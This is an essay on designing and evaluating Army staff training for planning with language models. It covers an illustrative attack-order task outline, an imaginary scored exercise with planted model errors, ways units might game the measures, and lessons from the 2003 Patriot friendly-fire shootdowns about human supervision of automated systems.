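Public reports mostly describe military staffs using language models for office work, teaching and experiments. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform on 31 August 2026. Personnel can use it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* (Task & Purpose) reports that the soldiers who write the Army's manuals started with a tool called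 CamoGPT and now also use versions of Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, an article from the military's news service, DVIDS, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, a doctrine writer who treats the model like a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information". His approach would suit a planning staff too, since an operations officer would check a new lieutenant's figures before building a plan on them. But a language model often sounds equally confident about all its figures, whereas a lieutenant can usually say which ones he was unsure about.

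COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool from the Army Research Laboratory, is the closest match to the outline's setting. It generates and compares courses of action, and officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes its use in a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory hopes to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. If it succeeds, a staff with 12 hours to plan could spend most of that time deciding whether to trust the plan.

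At the Army's staff college, 32 students spent a day testing courses of action in an AI wargame. They completed nine turns, compared with about two in a normal dice-driven game, and read about a page and a half of output each turn. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* adds that students and faculty first had two hours of instruction that covered writing prompts and overriding the output. Two hours is enough time to explain how to override the output, but probably not to practise recognizing when to do it.

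Higher headquarters are trying similar tools. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* mentions the Thunderforge planning project at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The 36 per cent figure is the vendor's claim, made in an advertisement for its e-book. None of these reports describes a brigade staff planning a real operation with a language model, so a drafter would be writing the task for a use the Army still seems to be testing.

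### The draft outline

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Illustrative draft written for this reference. It is not an official document, and no Army school has approved it. |
| Task | Prepare an Attack Order – Brigade Staff |
| Conditions | Division orders the brigade to attack across a river and wants the brigade's order in 12 hours. The staff has version 3 of a language model on a system approved for the exercise's data. The model reads files that the staff gives it, drafts estimates, and proposes and scores courses of action. The Army has tested it in open country but not on river crossings. Output may contain errors. The staff also has the division order, radio reports, drone video, engineer surveys and a list of protected sites. Reports of friendly positions are current for one hour and reports of enemy positions for six. The staff is also running the brigade's daily operations. Division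 answers questions within thirty minutes. The operations officer may reject any output, but only the commander may approve a course of action or a target. The model may become unavailable. |
| Standards | Within 12 hours, the staff issues an order based on a course of action that the commander chose from at least three. No position, target or restriction in the order conflicts with a current report. The staff rejects or escalates at least 80 per cent of the planted errors and rejects no more than 15 per cent of the sound outputs. |
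| Live fire | No. A computer simulates the forces. |
| Rating | P requires GO on every critical measure, on 80 per cent of leader measures and on 80 per cent of all scored items. Otherwise the rating is U. These conditions do not allow a T. |

The task title names a product that the evaluator can read. It does not mention AI, for the reasons given earlier. The executive officer in the steps below is the officer who runs the staff for the commander.

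| Item | Action | Type | Duty served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The commander issues planning guidance | Step | |
| 1a | The commander lists the kinds of output the staff must check, the triggers for escalation and who decides each case | Leader | Responsible |
| 2 | The staff sets up the model | Step | |
| 2a | The executive officer records the model's version and the date of each file it can read, and tells the staff which uses the Army has not tested | Leader | Traceable, Reliable |
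| 3 | The staff makes its first estimates by hand | Step | |
| 3a | The intelligence officer writes down the enemy's strength and likely actions before opening the model's estimate | Leader | Responsible |
| 4 | The staff checks the model's estimates | Step | |
| 4a | Before a claim on the commander's list enters the plan, a named officer compares it with a current report that did not come from the model, and logs the result | Critical | Responsible, Traceable |
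| 5 | The staff develops at least three courses of action | Step | |
| 5a | The operations officer has the staff draft at least one of them without the model | Leader | Governable |
| 6 | The staff compares the courses of action | Step | |
| 6a | The operations officer names important factors that the model's scores leave out and says whether they change the ranking | Leader | Responsible, Traceable |
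| 7 | The staff rejects or escalates 80 per cent of planted errors and rejects no more than 15 per cent of sound outputs | Step | Responsible |
| 7a | For each override, the responsible officer names the fault and the source that shows it | Leader | Responsible, Traceable |
| 8 | The staff refers doubtful outputs upward | Step | |
| 8a | The staff refers every output that meets one of the commander's triggers to the person with authority, with a recommendation and in time to change the plan | Critical | Responsible |
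| 9 | The staff keeps planning when the model is unavailable | Step | |
| 9a | Within ten minutes of losing the model, the executive officer assigns its work to named officers | Leader | Governable |
| 10 | The staff issues the order on time | Step | |
| 10a | The staff removes every position, target or restriction that conflicts with a current report before issuing the order | Critical | Responsible |
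| 10b | The operations officer tells the commander which parts of the order depend on unchecked output, and the commander accepts or rejects each part | Leader | Responsible |

The last column uses the Department of Defense's names for its AI ethical principles. "Responsible" covers judgment and care, and "Traceable" covers understanding the technology and being able to audit its methods and data. "Reliable" and "Governable" apply mainly to the people who build and test AI, so the outline covers only the staff's share of each. For "Reliable", the staff has to know which uses the Army has tested, and for "Governable", it has to be able to keep working after switching the model off. The outline has no measure for the fifth principle, on unintended bias, because 40 outputs from one exercise would be too few to reveal much about it.

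Measure 2a borrows from the Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted programming, which requires teams to record models, versions and significant datasets. MeriTalk reports that the instruction also bars programmers from entering non-public information into AI services unless those services run on the department's systems and have its approval. The outline has a similar condition because a real attack plan would normally be classified, and ChatGPT Mil is for unclassified work.

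Measures 5a and 9a keep the staff able to plan by hand. The foreword to an older U.S. Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, already reported a "significant loss of unit ability" to plan in detail, based on a decade of observations from deployed units and training centres. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0* (2021) has an artillery example that works much like 9a. Evaluators first remove the platoon leader, then cut off digital fire control so that the platoon has to calculate its firing data by hand, and finally add enemy artillery. The fictional battery commander expects each platoon to need several attempts.

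Measure 6a deals with the scores a model gives to competing plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, warns planners against relying too much on such numbers. He retells a story, which he calls apocryphal, in which Pentagon officials in 1967 fed a computer every figure they had, asked when they would win in Vietnam, and got the answer that they had won in 1965. He argues that numerical comparisons leave out things like morale and the enemy's reactions. An operations officer might therefore point out that the plan the model scored highest depends on a battalion that has not slept for two days.

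The evaluators would receive these notes with the outline:

1. Before the exercise, divide the model's text into 40 outputs, each a claim or recommendation that the plan could depend on. Keep the list of planted errors on a separate sheet.
2. Write down the time, place and people involved in each observation, so that evaluators can combine their notes afterwards.
3. Use two evaluators for 4a, 8a and 10a, and have them score without conferring.
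4. Before giving a GO on 4a, open the source in the log and find out where its information came from.
5. Count an escalation as a rejection only if the officer recommended rejecting the output.
6. If the staff asks the model further questions, keep scoring the original 40 outputs. Give credit for a real error that nobody planted.
7. Disconnect the model for one hour after the ninth hour, without warning.
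8. Propose a rating, but leave the assessment to the commander.

U.S. Army rules require the chief evaluator to hold at least the same rank as the evaluated commander, which for a brigade normally means a colonel. For evaluators in general, experience matters more than rank under the manual when a commander has to choose between them. A major who has used the model to plan may therefore judge measure 4a better than a lieutenant colonel who has not.

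### The scored run

In an imaginary run, the exercise starts at 0600, and the order is due at 1800. The trainers have planted errors in 10 of the 40 outputs, more than a good model would make. Two of the ten could get soldiers or civilians killed.

| Planted error | Type | Staff's response |
|---|---|---|
| The quarry has 14 enemy tanks (a patrol counted four) | False fact | Rejected |
| The supply route is 38 kilometres long (it is 58) | False fact | Rejected |
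| The weather forecast is yesterday's | Stale data | Rejected |
| **Critical:** Company B is at a farm (it left five hours ago) | Stale data | Accepted |
| An annex to the division order allows an early start (there is no such annex) | Invented source | Rejected |
| A numbered intelligence report says the enemy is withdrawing (nobody issued it) | Invented source | Rejected |
| **Critical:** The artillery plan does not mention a hospital beside one of the targets | Omitted constraint | Escalated |
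| The plan uses a road that division has reserved for another brigade | Omitted constraint | Escalated |
| The northern bridge can carry tanks, so the tanks should cross there (it cannot) | Wrong premise | Rejected |
| The enemy has one road-repair team, so it needs four hours to reopen a road (it has three teams and needs two hours) | Wrong premise | Accepted |

The staff rejected six errors and escalated two, recommending rejection both times. It also rejected three of the 30 sound outputs. Four of the five results in the table below meet the marks in the outline, but the result for critical measures does not.

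| Score | Result | Mark required | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected or escalated | 8 of 10 (80%) | At least 80% | Yes |
| Sound outputs rejected | 3 of 30 (10%) | No more than 15% | Yes |
| All scored items | 18 of 21 (86%) | At least 80% | Yes |
| Leader measures | 7 of 8 (88%) | At least 80% | Yes |
| Critical measures | 1 of 3 | All | No |

The staff failed one leader measure, 7a, because it rejected two of the sound outputs without naming a source that contradicted them. It passed 8a by referring the hospital and the road to division. It failed 4a and 10a because of Company B. The model drafted the company's position at 1600 from a file dated 1000, but the company had moved from the farm to a wood at 1055. The order then listed that wood as an artillery target, and firing on it would have meant shelling a position with more than a hundred of the brigade's own soldiers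 in it.

A percentage score gives an error in the weather forecast the same weight as an error in the position of Company B. If the two misses had fallen at random among the ten errors, there would have been a 38 per cent chance that at least one was critical (17 of the 45 possible pairs). A staff that caught nine errors but missed Company B's position would also fail, while one that caught eight could pass if it missed only the weather and the road repairs.

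The evaluators propose a U. This is harsher than usual, since the Army National Guard explains that missing a critical measure usually rules out only a T. The stricter rule seems right here because a P would mean the staff has the basics, and one of those is knowing where your own troops are before planning artillery fire. Under the Guard's rules, the brigade commander could still raise the rating to P after talking to the division commander, but that would be hard to justify before a retest because nothing the commander knows about the officers changes what was in the order.

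### The after-action review

The U.S. Army follows a training event with a discussion called an after-action review. Its manual gives the review four parts: what was supposed to happen, what did happen, what was right or wrong about it, and how to do the task to standard next time. A facilitator guides the discussion without telling the participants what was good or bad. In large units, often only the leaders attend, but evaluators can recommend other people. Here they should invite the captain who checked Company B's position, the sergeant who printed the map and the soldier who kept the radio log.

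The first part is short. The commander had put friendly positions on the list of claims to check, and the conditions allowed only reports less than an hour old. For the second part, the evaluators have combined the computer's records with their own notes.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | A clerk saves a file of friendly positions where the model can read it | File history |
| 1015 | A sergeant prints the operations map from the same file | Printer record |
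| 1055 | Company B leaves the farm for the wood | Exercise script |
| 1120 | The company's battalion reports the new position, and repeats it every hour | Radio log |
| 1500 | The evaluators disconnect the model | Evaluator's notes |
| 1600 | The model comes back and places Company B at the farm | Model's log |
| 1612 | Captain Hale compares this with the operations map and writes "Supported" | Verification log |
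| 1735 | The fires officer adds the wood to the artillery targets | Draft order |
| 1750 | The staff issues the order | Order |

The captain had made a check and recorded it honestly. One evaluator gave 4a a GO based on the log entry, and the other gave it a NO-GO after tracing the map back to the 1000 file. When they compared scores, they agreed on NO-GO because the map was neither current nor independent of the model's source.

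If the facilitator asked "Did you check the position?", Captain Hale could truthfully answer yes, and the discussion might end there. The manual recommends open-ended questions instead. These would be more useful:

- "Where did the positions on the map come from?"
- "How would this staff find out that a company had moved?"
- "What changed in the way you worked after the model came back?"
- "What did the fires officer know about the wood before adding it to the list?"

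The answers might show that nobody had marked the map with the time of its data, and that the soldier with the radio log was in another tent. The staff had planned by hand for an hour and was running late when the model came back online, so the captain used the nearest source. That explanation is plausible, but the evaluators would have to repeat the exercise without the interruption to find out whether the delay caused the mistake.

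In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force explains the enemy's plan. The trainer who planted the errors could likewise show the staff each error and the report that exposed it.

The third part should cover the other mistakes. The intelligence officer had written "two hours" for the road repair before opening the model's estimate, then changed it to four. Two hours was right, so this was over-reliance, although the attack would have ended before the enemy reopened the road under either estimate. All three wrong rejections came in the hour after the staff caught the first invented source. In one, the staff rejected a surprising tank position that the newest drone video confirmed, and nobody had opened the video. The staff also did several things well, including catching the omitted hospital, probably the hardest of the ten errors to notice.

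The review ends by giving each correction to a named leader.

| Problem | Retraining | Leader responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The captain used an old map to check old data | An hour's drill with 20 friendly positions, half of them out of date. The officer has to say when somebody last reported each position and who reported it. | Operations officer |
| The intelligence officer dropped a correct estimate | Ten short estimates. The officer has to give a reason from a report for each change to a first answer. | Intelligence officer |
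| The staff rejected sound outputs without a source | Ten surprising outputs, most of them correct. The staff has to find a contradicting report before rejecting one. | Executive officer |
| The map did not show the age of its data | A new rule that every printed map carries the time of its latest report, tested during the next exercise | Executive officer |

The staff then needs a retest but doesn't have to repeat all 12 hours. A three-hour exercise that begins with an approved course of action and ends with an order would retest 4a and 10a. The trainers should include a different critical error, such as a boundary that division has moved, because the staff will now be watching for old friendly positions.

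The outline needs correcting as well. The executive officer got a GO on 2a for recording the date of every file at 0630, but the file that caused the failure did not exist until 1000. The measure should also cover files the staff adds later. Until the responsible school changes the measure, the brigade can add the requirement to its own procedures.

The chief evaluator has ten working days to send a written report to the brigade and division commanders, with a copy to the senior commander who directed the evaluation. The report should include the log of Company B's position, because "8 of 10 errors caught" alone would make the result look much better than it was.

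### Changing the outline for targets or a weapon crew

The same outline needs different changes for a staff reviewing AI-nominated targets and for a crew supervising a weapon.

| Part | Target nominations | Weapon crew |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Prepare a Target List – Brigade Staff | Defend a Base Against Missiles – Air-Defence Crew |
| Conditions to add | The commander's criteria for targets, the rules of engagement, and who may approve each kind of target | The permitted targets, the area and period in which the weapon may fire, the warning time and any friendly aircraft nearby |
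| Steps to remove | 5 and 6 | 3, 5 and 6 |
| Main policy duty | Responsible | Appropriate care, under paragraph 1.2.b of the directive |
| Critical result | The staff recommends no target that fails the criteria or breaks a restriction | The operator stops every attack that falls outside the commander's limits |
| Excess caution | The staff rejects too many sound targets | The operator stops attacks on real missiles |

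For target nominations, the pass mark changes most. Only two of the ten errors in the planning run were critical, but almost any wrong target could kill the wrong people, so nearly every planted error should be critical and a standard of 80 per cent would make little sense. The limit on rejecting sound targets then matters even more, because without it the safest way to pass would be to reject everything. Measure 4a should cover every nomination if there is time, and if there isn't, the staff should hold back any it has not checked. The measure should also require a check of friendly positions near each target, since a correctly identified enemy gun is still a bad target if Company B has just reached it.

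The policy column might also change if the software sent targets straight to a launcher's crew instead of to the commander, because paragraph 1.2.b of the directive could then apply.

With only twenty seconds of warning, a weapon crew must do most of its checks before activating the weapon. The crew would compare the limits in the system with the commander's order, get the latest schedule of friendly flights and test the control that stops an attack. The commander would decide in advance what the operator should do if the display and the flight schedule don't match.

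The evaluator also has to separate the crew's mistakes from the designers'. Under the Department of Defense's directive, the display must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. If a friendly aircraft never appears on the display, the evaluator should report the fault to the people responsible for the weapon and not give the operator a NO-GO for failing to stop the attack. The operator should get a NO-GO if the aircraft appears and they do nothing.

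A crew's old score may no longer be valid after an update to the weapon's software. The directive requires a new senior review when algorithm changes take certain autonomous weapons outside what officials approved. A crew should repeat the evaluation after a change that large, and probably after smaller changes to the display or the kinds of target the weapon recognizes.

Trainers would need a simulator, because giving a live missile system a false target is too dangerous. They could show the crew 100 approaching objects, including five that the operator has to stop the system from attacking. One measure might be that the operator stops the attack within five seconds of the display identifying a friendly aircraft. To see whether the operator is paying attention during the other 95, the evaluator could pause the simulator a few times without warning, cover the display and ask what the system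 is attacking, why, and what would make the operator stop it.

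## How a unit can pass without exercising judgment

A staff that trains often on an outline like the one for the attack order will learn what its evaluators look for, such as log entries, named sources, prompt referrals and the number of errors caught. It can produce all of these without thinking much about the plan. Officers who are short of time will put their effort into whatever gets scored, so this can happen without any dishonesty.

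### Gaming the measures

The table gives five ways this could happen. They are predictions from how the measures work, not findings about real staffs.

| What the unit does | Trace in the records | What trainers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for show | Checks that take seconds, and almost no entries marked "Contradicted" or "Unresolved" | Question officers about a few entries picked at random |
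| Overrides to look independent | Overrides of harmless outputs, or new figures that barely differ from the old ones | Use some sets of output with no planted errors |
| Escalates to shed responsibility | Referrals that match none of the commander's triggers | Have the senior officer send some back for the staff to decide |
| Learns the planted errors | Officers go straight to the faulty item, and catch old errors far more often than new ones | Write new errors for each exercise |
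| Rates itself generously | Commanders' ratings above the evaluators' proposals, followed by a worse result at the next external evaluation | Keep both ratings on file, with the commander's reasons |

Asking officers about randomly chosen log entries is a fairly good way to catch faked checks. If they invented 10 of the 40 entries in a log, a random sample of five has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one invented entry. If they invented only four, the chance falls to 43 per cent.

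A fake override is harder to spot. Suppose the tool reports twelve tanks, and the intelligence officer rejects the figure and writes "eleven". The form records an override, but the plan doesn't change. The evaluator therefore has to compare the new figure with both the old one and the source.

A staff gains little by escalating every decision if evaluators score its recommendations. A nervous staff may still do it, because the person who makes the decision usually takes the blame.

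Leaked errors distort the score the most. In the earlier ten-error test, the weak staff, who catch 60 per cent of errors, have a 17 per cent chance of passing. If they have heard about four of the ten errors from another brigade, that chance rises to 54 per cent.

Generous ratings are hard to prevent. A unit's commander has to consult the next higher commander before raising a rating, but the higher commander also looks better if the rating is high.

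### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system provides the best evidence that crews can meet their training standard and still be unable to supervise a machine. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies what the radar has detected and recommends whether to fire, and an operator decides. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The two fatal Patriot accidents mentioned earlier were shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, took part in the laboratory's study of the shootdowns and describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

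The Patriot system's computer mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an Army report on how the service handled the human side of the system.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched for a target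 with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The standby rule had made any launch depend on a human decision, but the director did not realize that ordering the launchers to ready was that decision.

The crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of the engagements as successes and one as a probable success. Under an outline that scored only the response to enemy missiles, the unit would have looked excellent.

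The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

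Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills" over high-level judgment, and considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had weakened.

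Hawley argues that units had mistaken success in the drills for readiness to supervise the Patriot system. Crews qualified for duty by carrying out set procedures correctly. Earlier tests had shown that the computer sometimes misidentified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this, and the Patriot community encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

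In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls. Official rules already required "positive human control", a phrase nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, people considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console. They could easily come to accept the same thing as proof of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

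Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, but the board of inquiry agreed with him about the drills. It is less clear that better training would have saved the Tornado, given the time available and the poor identification system. The argument is stronger for the F/A-18, because a director who fully understood the automatic mode would probably have given a different order.

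### Whether the changes worked

The U.S. Army (2004) announced changes to hardware, software and tactics. By Hawley's account, the Army also accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to question the computer's identifications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the system still has the automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly fire.

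After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Escalating every firing decision reduced the risk of another wrong shot without improving the crews' judgment. The Air Force still held firing authority in 2017.

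Later tests suggest that the training changes did not solve the problem. Hawley observed that crews had completed their training events before a 2006 test of new software without reaching the performance objectives. Planners then rewrote and restricted parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent.

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reached similar conclusions for years. Its 2014 review, *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)*, found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. There was no money to fix this, and managers accepted the risk to the test results. In 2017 Patriot hit all five targets in its flight tests, but DOT&E still found the training inadequate, as it had been in three earlier tests.

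DOT&E also again asked the Army to test crews with a representative range of skill and to launch targets unannounced. These requests suggest that earlier crews were better than usual and knew roughly when to expect a target. A brigade could inflate its own results in the same way by sending its best planners to an exercise whose errors always appear on the second morning.

In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley was still reporting that crews made the same kinds of mistake in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews may have improved since then.

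### Judgment as practical wisdom

Better drills would help if the Patriot drills were bad, but *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any list of steps would be enough. The *InterAgency Journal* article, by two teachers at the Army's Command and General Staff School, uses Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. Aristotle distinguished this from technical skill, which follows fixed rules. Nobody can list in advance everything that might matter morally in a situation, so an officer can follow every rule on a list and still overlook something important.

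Aristotle held that people acquire virtues by practising them, as someone becomes brave by doing brave things. Ringquist and Thompson infer that officers who repeatedly defer to AI are practising deference. The officers' judgment could weaken even while the tool makes their decisions more accurate, and a rising score would hide the loss. Ringquist and Thompson don't recommend avoiding AI, since an officer who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

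This argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of officers' judgment before and after they start using AI. A unit could test it by having the same officers plan by hand every six months and comparing the results. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI. The attack outline does this on a small scale by including a hand-drafted course of action.

A good process can fail even without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when his Ranger platoon had been in action for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

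An evaluator with a checklist might well have given Ramos a GO, because he had several sources, the authority to decide and a clear sense of responsibility. The checklist would not have covered the possibility that all his sources were wrong for the same reason. The snipers and machine-gunners may have been watching the same people, and the intercepts would have led both to expect an enemy.

Ramos concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because "AI computes; it does not judge". But he also thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. His story is a good argument against treating a completed checklist as judgment. His platoon was full of experienced people, so the story is a weaker argument for relying on experience.

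### Tests that reach further

Someone defending a training standard could accept most of this and reply that the standard only sets a minimum. A driving test screens out people who can't stop a car, even though it doesn't show that those who pass will drive wisely later. Similarly, a training standard can screen out officers who can't find the date on a report and so aren't ready to decide how much to trust it.

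Other methods can test more than the minimum. In an unscripted scenario, trainers set up a situation and let the staff's choices determine what happens next. The Defense Science Board's classified report, in an extract that Hawley quotes, called for Patriot training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises".

An evaluator can also question officers aloud, changing one fact at a time. After the staff refers a target beside a hospital to division, the evaluator might ask, "What if the hospital had closed last month?" An officer who understands the rule will probably ask who is in the building now, while one who has only memorized "refer hospitals" will struggle to answer.

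Experienced officers could then rate the quality of the reasoning, although evaluators tend to agree less about judgment than about simple actions. Trainees' ratings of themselves are a poor substitute because, as Hawley points out, operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

There is little evidence that such training improves judgment in new situations. In the smaller Berlin experiment, practice with one kind of failure did not help students notice another. Patriot crews trained on incidents like those of 2003 and still made mistakes when a test departed from its script. In both cases, people seem to have learned to handle the kinds of surprises they had practiced.

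However, neither case is a fair test of a full programme. The Berlin training was brief. For Patriot, Hawley says the Army mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and operators still left their jobs before becoming truly proficient. The Army had not adopted the new training approaches that experts recommended. The Patriot results count against adding a few scenarios to a short course, but they don't show whether several years of varied, difficult cases would work.

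Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, because humans are very poor at staying alert when nothing happens. The general who asked for the laboratory's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Trainers can at least find out how much of a score comes from familiarity by keeping one type of error out of practice, using it only in scored exercises and reporting the result separately. A staff that catches nine of ten familiar errors but only three of ten unfamiliar ones has mostly learned to spot the errors it practiced. The reserved type would have to change each time, because the unit will remember it.

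### When the fault lies elsewhere

A standard for operators can also shift blame onto them for other people's decisions. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He traced the causes to choices that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders made over many years.

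*Machine Failing* (2024) argues more generally that the way the military buys systems and develops software contributes to accidents. Its cases include Patriot and the USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing 10 sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Training can become a way to avoid fixing a design. In the Patriot programme, people often dismissed operators' difficulties as training issues to deal with later, and Hawley found that most were never addressed. Calling something a training problem made it easier to ignore because Army rules required programme managers to submit a plan for correcting faulty equipment, but did not require the commands responsible for training to submit one for faulty training.

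The pace of work can also make good judgment impossible. Ringquist and Thompson cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza treated AI output as target recommendations within twenty seconds or less, and that the main criterion was whether the person was male. They caution that accusations about these systems are often overgeneralized. They also mention a 2025 goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 officers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Few officers, however well trained, could open a separate report, compare it with the output and record the result in that time.

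Kahn puts more weight on users. She argues that the main risks come from how people use AI and sometimes rely on it too much, and that militaries are unusually able to influence this through testing, doctrine and training. But she also warns that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". Training is worth improving on either view, but it cannot make up for a display that hides necessary information or a schedule that leaves no time to use it.

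To find out why a crew failed, trainers could run the same scenario with a very experienced crew, then again with more time or a clearer display. If the experienced crew also fails at first but succeeds with more time, retraining the original crew is unlikely to help. Similarly, the Army's evaluators concluded from the 2006 Patriot test that the new software required more of operators than the current training standard provided.

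A training standard can show whether a particular crew, with a particular tool and a set amount of time, notices the faults it should, but not whether the Army should have bought the tool or whether the time allowed was reasonable. The evaluator should therefore record the conditions alongside the score, and report any failure caused by an impossible deadline to the commander who set that deadline.
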